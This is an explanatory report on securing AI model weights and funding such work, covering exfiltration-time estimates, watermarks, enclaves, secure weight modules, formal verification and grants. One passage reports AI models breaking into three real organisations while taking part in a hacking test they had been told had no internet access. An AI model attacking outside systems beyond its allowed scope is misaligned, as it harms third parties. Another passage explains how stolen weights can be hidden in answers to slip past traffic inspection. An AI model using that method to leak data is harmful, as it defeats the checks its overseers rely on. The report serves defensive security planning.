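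### What the thief can hide in

Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a public service. The thief has broken into the server but can send data out only by hiding it in the answers to fake accounts, because the developer inspects all other traffic. The time needed in days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The example uses a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of one tenth.

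If each user receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the file 32-fold reduces this to 188 days. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it. Adding half an hour of speech shortens the compressed theft to under five hours. The model omits important factors, such as the higher risk of discovery when a thief sends more data, and 32-fold compression is slightly more than any level tested in the table.

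Image output shortens the time needed to steal a language model's weights more than compression does, so a developer could gain a lot by keeping image generation separate from the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on its own servers and tightly limiting the data they send, even to the machines that produce images and speech. They also show why a developer should account for compression when setting that limit. At the SL5 draft's hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, sending a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, but 14-fold compression would reduce that to less than two days.

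### Three defences for the weights themselves

Removing regular patterns from a model's weights is one way to make them harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a model with a penalty on correlations between rows of weights, but this made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

Brown and colleagues also examined a defence against thieves who steal a model's weights a little at a time. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, so a server can keep switching between them to stop pieces stolen on different days from fitting together. However, a thief can use standard linear algebra to convert the pieces to a common form. The researchers got one layer working again after a few dozen steps of training, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

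The paper favours a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records where and when the developer held that copy. Adding it to one layer takes a tenth of a second on a single chip. The code remained readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but this is a mild test compared with the billion tokens used to repair a compressed model. The paper also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

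A watermark could prove that a model found elsewhere was stolen and show which server it came from, which could support a threat of sanctions against the thief. It doesn't prevent theft, however, and someone has to examine the stolen file to find it. An intelligence service that uses the model secretly will not make the file available.

Open Philanthropy and MATS supported the study, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power. A developer could use the results without buying anything from the researchers, so such studies are natural for donors to fund.

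### Confidential computing

All these measures assume that the thief can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the thief from reading them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that it relies on secrets inside the chip and works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
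2. When a secure enclave starts up, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Software cannot read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation.
4. The owner of the weights checks the signature, makes sure that the report is new, and compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.
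5. If they match, the owner sends the enclave the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy, over a connection that only that enclave can read.

A cloud technician who copies encrypted memory gets only scrambled data, and an intruder who alters the software before it loads never receives the decryption key. This protection would help most where a developer has least control, for example when its model runs on a customer's own servers.

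A hash proves that a particular program is running, but not that it is safe. Outsiders can check the program's safety only if they can read its source code, build it themselves and get the same hash. Even then, a flaw in any layer inside the enclave could expose the weights. Users also have to trust the chip maker, because it keeps the lowest layers of software secret and certifies the keys.

Attackers have other ways to get information out of a secure enclave. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list known weaknesses of earlier secure hardware, including deliberately induced faults and side-channel leaks, such as the time an operation takes. They warn that large clusters give attackers more to observe, since the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. The enclave also doesn't prevent distillation, because it has to let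 the model's answers out.

Gekker and colleagues do not think existing enclaves could withstand a sustained attack by one of the most capable states. The enclaves are still useful against accidents, rogue cloud staff, and many criminals.

Confidential computing has matured since RAND judged it unready for production in 2024. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure has a service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets customers verify which model and software version they are using. Nvidia's H100 chip supports enclaves. Trask, Messing and colleagues, citing an Nvidia publication, say that using them slows the chip by less than 5 per cent.

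Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Developers have trouble managing keys for large numbers of machines, and a security team can't easily investigate a break-in when it isn't allowed to look inside the enclave. Attestations from different manufacturers have no common format. Most current projects also protect only finished models, not training.

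Companies are paying for most of this work. Microsoft is working with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and business customers increasingly want proof that nobody at the AI company can read their data. Donors would therefore add little by funding an ordinary confidential service. Their money would be better spent on shared tools, such as a common attestation format.

### The secure weight module

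Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module to protect against attackers who could defeat an enclave. The module, a version of RAND's idea of a hardware security module for AI, is a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside. An enclave is part of a general-purpose machine, with an operating system and drivers that may contain flaws. The module would have no operating system or drivers, and would accept only a few commands, mainly requests for answers.

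Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips, but a weight module would need something close to a full AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. Gekker and colleagues suggest a chip that can carry out only the operations needed for inference. Its weights would sit in write-once memory, and fixed connections would keep them separate from the memory that holds questions and answers. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. The largest models would also need either a very large sealed case or several modules that exchange data securely, because a trillion parameters at 16 bits would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips.

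The tamper-resistant case is also hard to build. The main American standard for tamper-resistant modules, FIPS 140-3, was not written with state attackers in mind. To resist them, the module would have to detect drilling or probing, erase its secrets in time, and hide the electrical and electromagnetic signals that could reveal them. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states needs another 18 months to four years of development.

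Even a perfect protective enclosure would leak some information, because every answer reveals a little about the model. Gekker and colleagues suggest adding noise, hiding the model's internal reasoning and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades proving that hardware security modules can use a key without revealing it, but nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

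The developer must also be able to update the device without giving attackers a way in, and someone has to hold the keys that authorise updates. A complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues want it to slow a model by less than 10 per cent, and think the main obstacle to meeting that target is chip design rather than security.

Few customers need protection against the most capable states, so chip makers have less reason to build it than to build ordinary confidential computing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported TamperSec's hardware security work with about $1 million over two rounds. That can pay a small team to develop tamper-resistant enclosures, but it is far too little to design a frontier AI chip.

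### Proving that a limit holds

A team that tests a cap on outgoing data can show that its own attempts to get around the cap failed. Formal verification goes further and proves that no attempt of a certain kind can succeed. Engineers write the property they want to prove as a mathematical statement, for example that a server never sends more than ten gigabytes a day to outside networks. They describe the behavior of the program or network in the same mathematical language, and software checks a proof that the property holds for every possible input.

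Gekker and colleagues list several properties that would help contain both intruders and AI agents. Engineers could prove that outgoing data stays under a cap, that two groups of machines cannot exchange information, or that a log records every action and nobody can alter it. The cap is a promising place to start because it is easy to state and the proof doesn't depend on understanding the AI model.

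A proof covers only the properties and assumptions stated in it. If it assumes that all data leaves through one network card, it doesn't cover a second card that a technician installs later. It also can't show that a model has good intentions, since nobody knows how to express that mathematically. The method is therefore best for small, critical components that rarely change, which excludes much of the software at a fast-moving AI company.

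Formal verification has been rare because few engineers know how to do it and each proof takes a lot of work. Gekker and colleagues think AI agents could greatly reduce that work. An agent can write a long proof and a simple program can check it, so the developer doesn't have to trust the agent. A person still has to check that the statement being proved describes the right property.

Coefficient Giving supported Theorem, which began as a research nonprofit and became a startup backed by Y Combinator. Theorem develops formal verification for AI-written code, which has a much larger market than security at frontier developers. One way a grant can succeed is for donors to pay for early research and investors to pay for the product, although the product may end up serving customers other than frontier developers. The Foresight Institute's programme has also covered formal verification.

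### What OpenMined's grant paid for

In 2025, Open Philanthropy granted the OpenMined Foundation about $10.9 million over two years, according to Good Ventures. The grant funds work on evaluating frontier models in enclaves with PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. Open Philanthropy had also supported OpenMined in 2023. Other donors had backed its earlier work on privacy, including the Sloan Foundation, whose *Open Collective Foundation* (2021) records $648,000 for tools that let researchers study sensitive data.

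An outside evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, and a developer wants to keep its model's weights secret. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them, and they may end up in training data, perhaps by accident. Later models will then score higher than they should. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights.

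With PySyft, the developer and the evaluator use a shared enclave. One of them starts it and pays for it, and that side can switch it off but has no other privilege. Both check the attestation. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code. Each can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides approve it. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

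OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset, so there were no real secrets to protect. The process took 28 minutes: 71 seconds to move the files and run the test, and the rest for people to agree on what to run.

The first test with real secrets came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that Brundage founded, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*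 credits Coefficient Giving with supporting the work from early prototypes to this deployment.

### How far the pilot got

The pilot ran on a single H100 chip in Google's own cloud. An enclave normally protects its users because the cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to get at their data. In this pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from their own cloud provider. Google's services also checked the attestation. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's engineers found it too difficult to remove all the proprietary code, so nobody outside Google could inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

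Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose these limits. The limits don't mean that Google saw the questions, but they did require AVERI to trust Google more than the design is supposed to require. The pilot still shows that a large developer's lawyers and security staff would agree to put a commercial model's weights through the process.

The benefit for weight security is smaller than the grant's size suggests. Most outside evaluators never receive a frontier model's weights and only send it questions, so the enclave mainly protects their questions. It would do more for weight security in tests that examine a model's internal workings, because evaluators could run them without copying the weights to their own, perhaps less secure, networks. More broadly, the enclave would help auditors and treaty inspectors examine information that developers want to keep secret.

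In March 2026, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) described a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems for the American government. The two organizations will study confidential evaluations, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't require any developer to take part.

The grant should run until about mid-2027. By then a reasonable donor would want to see a test on a model too large for one chip, with an attestation that someone other than the developer has checked. Trask, Messing and colleagues name large clusters as the next step.

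### Why donors pay for prototypes

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could pay for a project of this size many times over. They built the underlying enclaves with their own money because customers will pay to keep their data private. The market for confidential tests by outside evaluators is much smaller. Evaluators are often nonprofits or small public bodies, and much of the benefit of an honest test goes to people other than the developer and the evaluator.

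Donors can also fund a neutral party. An evaluator has good reason to be wary of the developer's software, and the developer may be just as wary of the evaluator's. A nonprofit with open-source code is easier for both to accept. However, OpenMined has ties to Google. The report on the pilot has 30 authors, half of whom give Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. These ties probably helped the project pass Google's internal reviews, but a government or a rival developer might prefer to have the tests run by someone without them.

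Timing is another reason, because chip makers plan years ahead. They are unlikely to add a feature that no customer has asked for and that may not work. Building a prototype is a fairly cheap way to find out whether the feature works. It might also help create demand, because a government can more easily require a protection once someone has shown that it works.

The case against these grants is that companies may wait for charities to do their research, or may have been about to do it themselves. Google assigned many of its own staff to the pilot, so it evidently valued the result, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have started without OpenMined. The grant was most likely to make a difference in building a tool that competing developers and governments could all use, since a developer working alone would have had little reason to make its tool suit anyone else.

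### Why prototypes get stuck

A working prototype is still far from ready for a production cluster, which has thousands of chips and engineers under pressure to keep the service online. A method that works on one chip may fail when many chips must exchange encrypted data at high speed. It may also require changes to code that engineers don't have time to rewrite, as Google found even with a fairly small model. The security team may reject the method as a new risk if they can't see what is happening inside.

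Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the main bottleneck in confidential evaluations is now the time needed for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. Each new pair of organisations may have to repeat much of that work until there are standard contracts and a simple way to see that an enclave is safe, like the lock icon in a web browser.

Hardware prototypes carry the greatest risk. A small company can show that its sealed case resists drilling, but it can't fit the case around a frontier chip without the chip maker's help. Developers may also have moved to a new generation of chips by the time it finishes. Gekker and colleagues advise projects in confidential computing to work with existing hardware and remove specific obstacles to its use. Following this advice makes adoption more likely, but it would rule out the secure weight module, which may be the only one of these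 technologies that could protect weights in use from a top-priority attack by a state.

A donor can reduce the risk by asking before the first payment who will run the finished product. An agreement to test it from a named engineer at a developer or cloud company is better evidence than a general letter of support. The Foresight Institute sometimes pays larger grants in instalments and makes the later ones depend on progress. For a hardware project, an early instalment could pay for a laboratory demonstration and a later one for a trial in a real data centre. If no data centre will host the trial, the donor finds out before most of the money is spent.

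## Grants for training, services and new organisations

Information security depends on engineers to run protective hardware and specialists who can tell whether a company follows a standard. Such people were scarce when Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018 to help the organisations it funded. The expert would work out which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and build a field of specialists concerned with global catastrophes. The post was still empty when Zabel and Muehlhauser described the search in 2019.

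### Why the search failed

Senior security professionals told Open Philanthropy that they worked in a "seller's market". A talented expert could choose among jobs with large teams, demanding projects and six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's position carried less prestige and didn't match any recognised job title, which made it look risky.

The funder also had difficulties that a higher salary would not have solved. Its staff knew too little about security to judge candidates with confidence. They hesitated to hire anyone who would learn the weak points of many organisations' systems. They also feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with the expert, even against their better judgement, because the expert came from their funder.

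Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore hoped that people already worried about catastrophic risks would learn security. Such people would find the unusual jobs more attractive and might think harder about attacks by states. In the post, they tentatively advised training in a leading industry team, such as Google's, or in an agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, though the people they consulted disagreed about the best route. One reader commented that they had applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google because of the post.

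### Demand in 2019 and in 2026

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated in 2019 that there was demand for roughly 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified.

Demand has probably already passed 25, well before 2029. Anthropic's security team had a few dozen people by early 2024, and about 100 people had joined the SL5 Task Force's technical work by March 2026. Whether demand has passed 75 depends on which jobs count, because most of the task force's participants had other employers and much of a developer's security work is the same as at any large company.

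80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, added information security to its highest-ranked career paths in April 2023. In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, it reported that AI laboratories often described these posts as very important but hard to fill. It also cited an official forecast that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031. Employers lose nothing by claiming a shortage, so their claims are weaker evidence of one than long-standing vacancies or rising pay would be.

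By 2026 the advice favoured people who already had security experience. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI security* argues that a security professional can pick up the necessary AI knowledge fairly easily, while an AI researcher needs a long time to learn to think like an attacker. Many leaders in AI safety lack practical security experience, and some propose ideas without knowing that security specialists have already worked on them. The review gives no headcount but describes shortages throughout the field, with far more junior than senior staff. The worst shortages are of people who work on infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and of people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning.

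### Courses, services and conferences

Grants for training were small, and most went to teaching beginners. Open Philanthropy gave Effective Altruism Israel $139,228 for its talent pilot, but no account of the results appears to be public. A $42,807 grant supported a bootcamp for students that lasted several weeks. The grant record, Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, does not include the number of students or what they did afterwards.

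Conjecture's four-week course received $223,134, or about $11,000 for each of its twenty planned places. Good Ventures' description of the grant doesn't include how many people finished the course or found work in security. Funders usually write such descriptions when they award a grant, so the omission doesn't mean the course failed. But a donor deciding whether to fund another such course would have no published results to consult.

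Four weeks is also much shorter than the years in industry that Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind. A course of that length can teach AI researchers how thieves reach model weights and when to call a specialist, but it can't prepare them to run a developer's defences.

Newer programmes recruit people who need less teaching. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month, mostly remote programme in which experienced cybersecurity professionals join small research teams with expert advisers. The teams are expected to produce publishable results, which a funder can judge before anyone changes jobs. In 2026, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, used the same board to advertise a seven-day bootcamp in Las Vegas for experienced security professionals. A week is more likely to be enough for people who mainly need to learn about AI.

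Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $239,061 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy. Its graduates could be useful in government, which would write any security rules for AI developers but pays less than those companies do. The grant description does not list the fellows or their later jobs.

Open Philanthropy also paid Wavefront Security $206,464 to provide subsidised security services to nonprofits. This work resembles part of the job that Open Philanthropy could not fill in 2018. A small charity rarely needs a full-time security expert, and several can share one firm. However, the shared firm learns the weaknesses of many organisations, a risk that worried Open Philanthropy in 2018. The grant protects AI developers only indirectly, for example if a charity holds unpublished research on how to attack their systems. The grant description does not say how many charities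 used the service.

Mentoring can lead people into the field indirectly. Thiergart joined the training programme MATS in 2023 as a student of Alex Turner and worked on steering a model's behaviour through its internal activity. By 2026 MATS listed her as a mentor in founding organisations and building the field. She went on to lead a security project, but this cannot be credited to any single programme because she had also led research elsewhere and held several other fellowships.

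The AI Security Forum, a conference held alongside the hacker convention DEF CON, drew about 200 people to Las Vegas in August 2025. Anthropic's head of security spoke about the difficulties of reaching ASL-3. Jacob Lagerros, the chief executive of Ulyssean, demonstrated how an attacker could study one of the world's largest AI construction sites using satellite pictures, amateur drone recordings and utility diagrams. At such events, a developer's security staff can discuss problems with their peers that they would not describe in a published policy. The forum's programme includes no figures on jobs or projects that resulted.

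### Would they have joined the developers anyway?

Frontier developers pay very well and can recruit for themselves. If a course graduate would have joined one without the course, the donor's money made no difference. Even if the graduate joined because of the course, the developer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. Zabel and Muehlhauser allowed for this in 2019, writing that a member of a developer's security team could do a lot of good if they were "better than their replacement" or understood the problem of AI safety better.

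Suppose, for illustration, that five of the twenty people on Conjecture's course took security jobs at developers, and that three of them would have done so anyway. The $223,000 grant then changed two careers, at about $112,000 each. If the developer would have filled one of those two posts with an equally good applicant, the grant added one specialist for the full $223,000. That is about a year's pay for a well-paid expert, and the benefit to the public could be many times larger if the specialist helped to prevent a theft. If all five would have found the jobs anyway, the grant added no specialists, so the benefit of preventing a theft could not justify it.

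The shortage makes the worry less serious, because when posts stay empty for months, a new specialist adds to the workforce rather than displacing someone. But the shortage is worst among senior people, and a short course for students does little to relieve that in the short term. An experienced professional who moves to a developer fills a senior post at once but leaves a gap elsewhere, perhaps at a hospital or a power company. Developers also have the money and the motive to recruit such people themselves.

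A donor is therefore more likely to make a difference by training people for work that developers don't pay for, such as writing standards, advising governments or checking the developers' claims. Some of these people will later leave for a developer, and the donor will have subsidised its recruitment. People also move the other way, as Ladish did when he moved from Anthropic's security team to Palisade Research.

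Career advisers tell newcomers that security skills will earn them a good living even if they never work on catastrophic risk. This gives students a good reason to take a security course, but it is a weak reason for donors to fund one, because graduates who take security jobs elsewhere, such as at banks, don't make frontier developers safer.

Funders could learn much more than they have so far about how courses affect careers, at little cost. A course with more good applicants than places could choose at random among the borderline ones, then ask everyone a year later where they worked. With twenty places the result would be rough, but several courses could pool their data.

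### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Tel Aviv as Pattern Labs. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (2026), date the company to 2023, a year before RAND published the study of model weights that Lahav co-wrote. Lahav therefore helped define the five security levels while running a company that hoped to sell security to developers.

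Irregular's main product is a set of simulated computer networks in which developers test their models' ability to hack and to resist attack. The company has said it earns millions of dollars a year. In 2025 it raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia. That is about thirty times the combined total of the nine grants that most clearly went to developer security. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported in September 2026 that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round, which had not yet closed. Irregular then had 50 employees, and its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

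Investors evidently saw the opportunity without a charity's help. But the testing that developers buy most readily differs from protection against spies. The organisers of the 2025 AI Security Forum described improving AI companies' own security as one of several aims of Lahav's company. A commercial firm has to sell what its customers want, and they may care more about finding out what a new model can do than about stopping a foreign state from getting its weights.

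One supplier's mistake can affect several developers, as happened with Irregular in the summer of 2026. Irregular had left a route to the internet open in a test that was supposed to have none. Anthropic had told its model Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and during the tests its models broke into three real organisations. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in another company's service, and OpenAI's models hacked the website of an institution that OpenAI did not name. Globes reported that Irregular later accepted part of the blame but also pointed to the way its customers had set up their software.

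*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four developers in late July. The developers informed the public separately, with Google last. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the cases to a single test scenario, which the company had corrected before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. Irregular said it had withheld the report until all the customers involved had commented publicly. The Record noted that Irregular still gave no total number of incidents and used words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the same outlet that the account contained "a lot of marketing spin".

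Irregular had a commercial reason to let its customers speak first, but outside organisations that the models might have attacked would have preferred a prompt and complete count. The episode apparently did the company little harm, since Omer Nevo said in September that Irregular had deepened its work with the leading laboratories. Developers may have judged the mistake forgivable, or they may have had few other suppliers.

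### Grant, investment or revenue

When a developer knows it needs a security service, the simplest way to fund the work is to sell the service to the developer. Developers now know they need tests of their models' hacking skills, so a donor who subsidised those tests would mostly save money for very rich companies.

Investment suits a product that takes years to develop before it can be sold, provided enough customers will eventually want it. That condition is hard to meet for protection against the most capable states, because there are only about five frontier developers. A start-up under pressure from its investors may drop the hardest work and sell something simpler to banks. At the 2025 forum, Alexis Carlier, who runs the start-up Asymmetric Security, planned to argue that very few projects were using AI to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, despite a boom in AI-powered security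 products. 80,000 Hours calls security a crowded market in which very few firms try to defend AI systems against states. It expects commercial demand to rise as developers grow and governments adopt new rules.

Philanthropists can also invest in start-ups, and may get their money back. Suppose a donor invests $1 million in a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of returning $8 million and will otherwise return nothing. The average return is $800,000, so the investment costs the donor $200,000 on average, a fifth of the cost of a $1 million grant. The saving is worthwhile only if ordinary investors, such as Sequoia, would have refused the same terms, because otherwise the donor merely takes their place. A donor can add something by investing earlier than others, or by accepting a lower return in exchange for the start-up's promise to keep working on defences against attacks by states.

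Grants remain the best choice for work whose results everyone can use for free, such as a published standard or a list of ways to attack a model. They also suit the months an engineer spends finding out whether an idea could become a company. 80,000 Hours names three sources of support for founders: Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures. It also warns people entering the field that what they build may not be used much.

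A project can move from one kind of funding to another, as Theorem did when it turned from a research nonprofit into a start-up. Ulyssean has received general support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund while developing security tools it could one day sell. A donor who makes such a grant should decide in advance what will happen if the project becomes profitable. The agreement could, for instance, turn the grant into shares or require the company to publish the research.

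### When advisers sell compliance

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team to test a developer's defences, and Irregular sells security tests. Someone with no financial motive could also recommend outside tests, so this overlap doesn't discredit the benchmark. Bias is more likely in the details of a standard. Although a firm that sells tests gains nothing when developers delete forgotten copies of their weights, it gains if a standard requires tests every three months rather than every year, or sets conditions that few of its competitors can meet.

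A testing firm's incentives change once a developer becomes its customer. There are so few developers that losing one would seriously hurt the firm's business, so it has reason to judge its customers leniently. The same firm could therefore favour a strict standard but be lenient when assessing whether its customers meet it. The public would then believe that developers had met a demanding standard when they had not.

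Barring everyone with a commercial interest from writing standards would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. 80,000 Hours describes the field as "densely interconnected", with organisations that write papers together and share offices. Lagerros helped organise an AI Security Forum at which Lahav presented RAND's study, and appeared at a later one as head of a start-up. A speaker list for another AI Security Forum includes a programme officer from Coefficient Giving, an investor from Halcyon Ventures and the founders of two security start-ups. These contacts help a new company find money and customers quickly. They also make it harder for a grantmaker to get an independent opinion on a project, because the person asked may well have ties to it.

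Disclosing interests, as Gekker and colleagues' agenda does, lets readers discount a recommendation but does not give them a second opinion. Donors can pay reviewers outside the field to provide one, or support a second testing firm so that customers have a real choice. They could also require any tester they fund to publish a full count of its incidents within a fixed time, which its customers have little reason to require.

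Security Level 5, the organisation behind the draft SL5 standard, may soon face the same problem. 80,000 Hours lists it as an example of a "for-profit or startup" in the field. There is no sign that it sells compliance with its own standard, but it would be well placed to. Its donors could avoid the problem by paying a separate body, with nothing to sell, to maintain the standard and decide who has met it.
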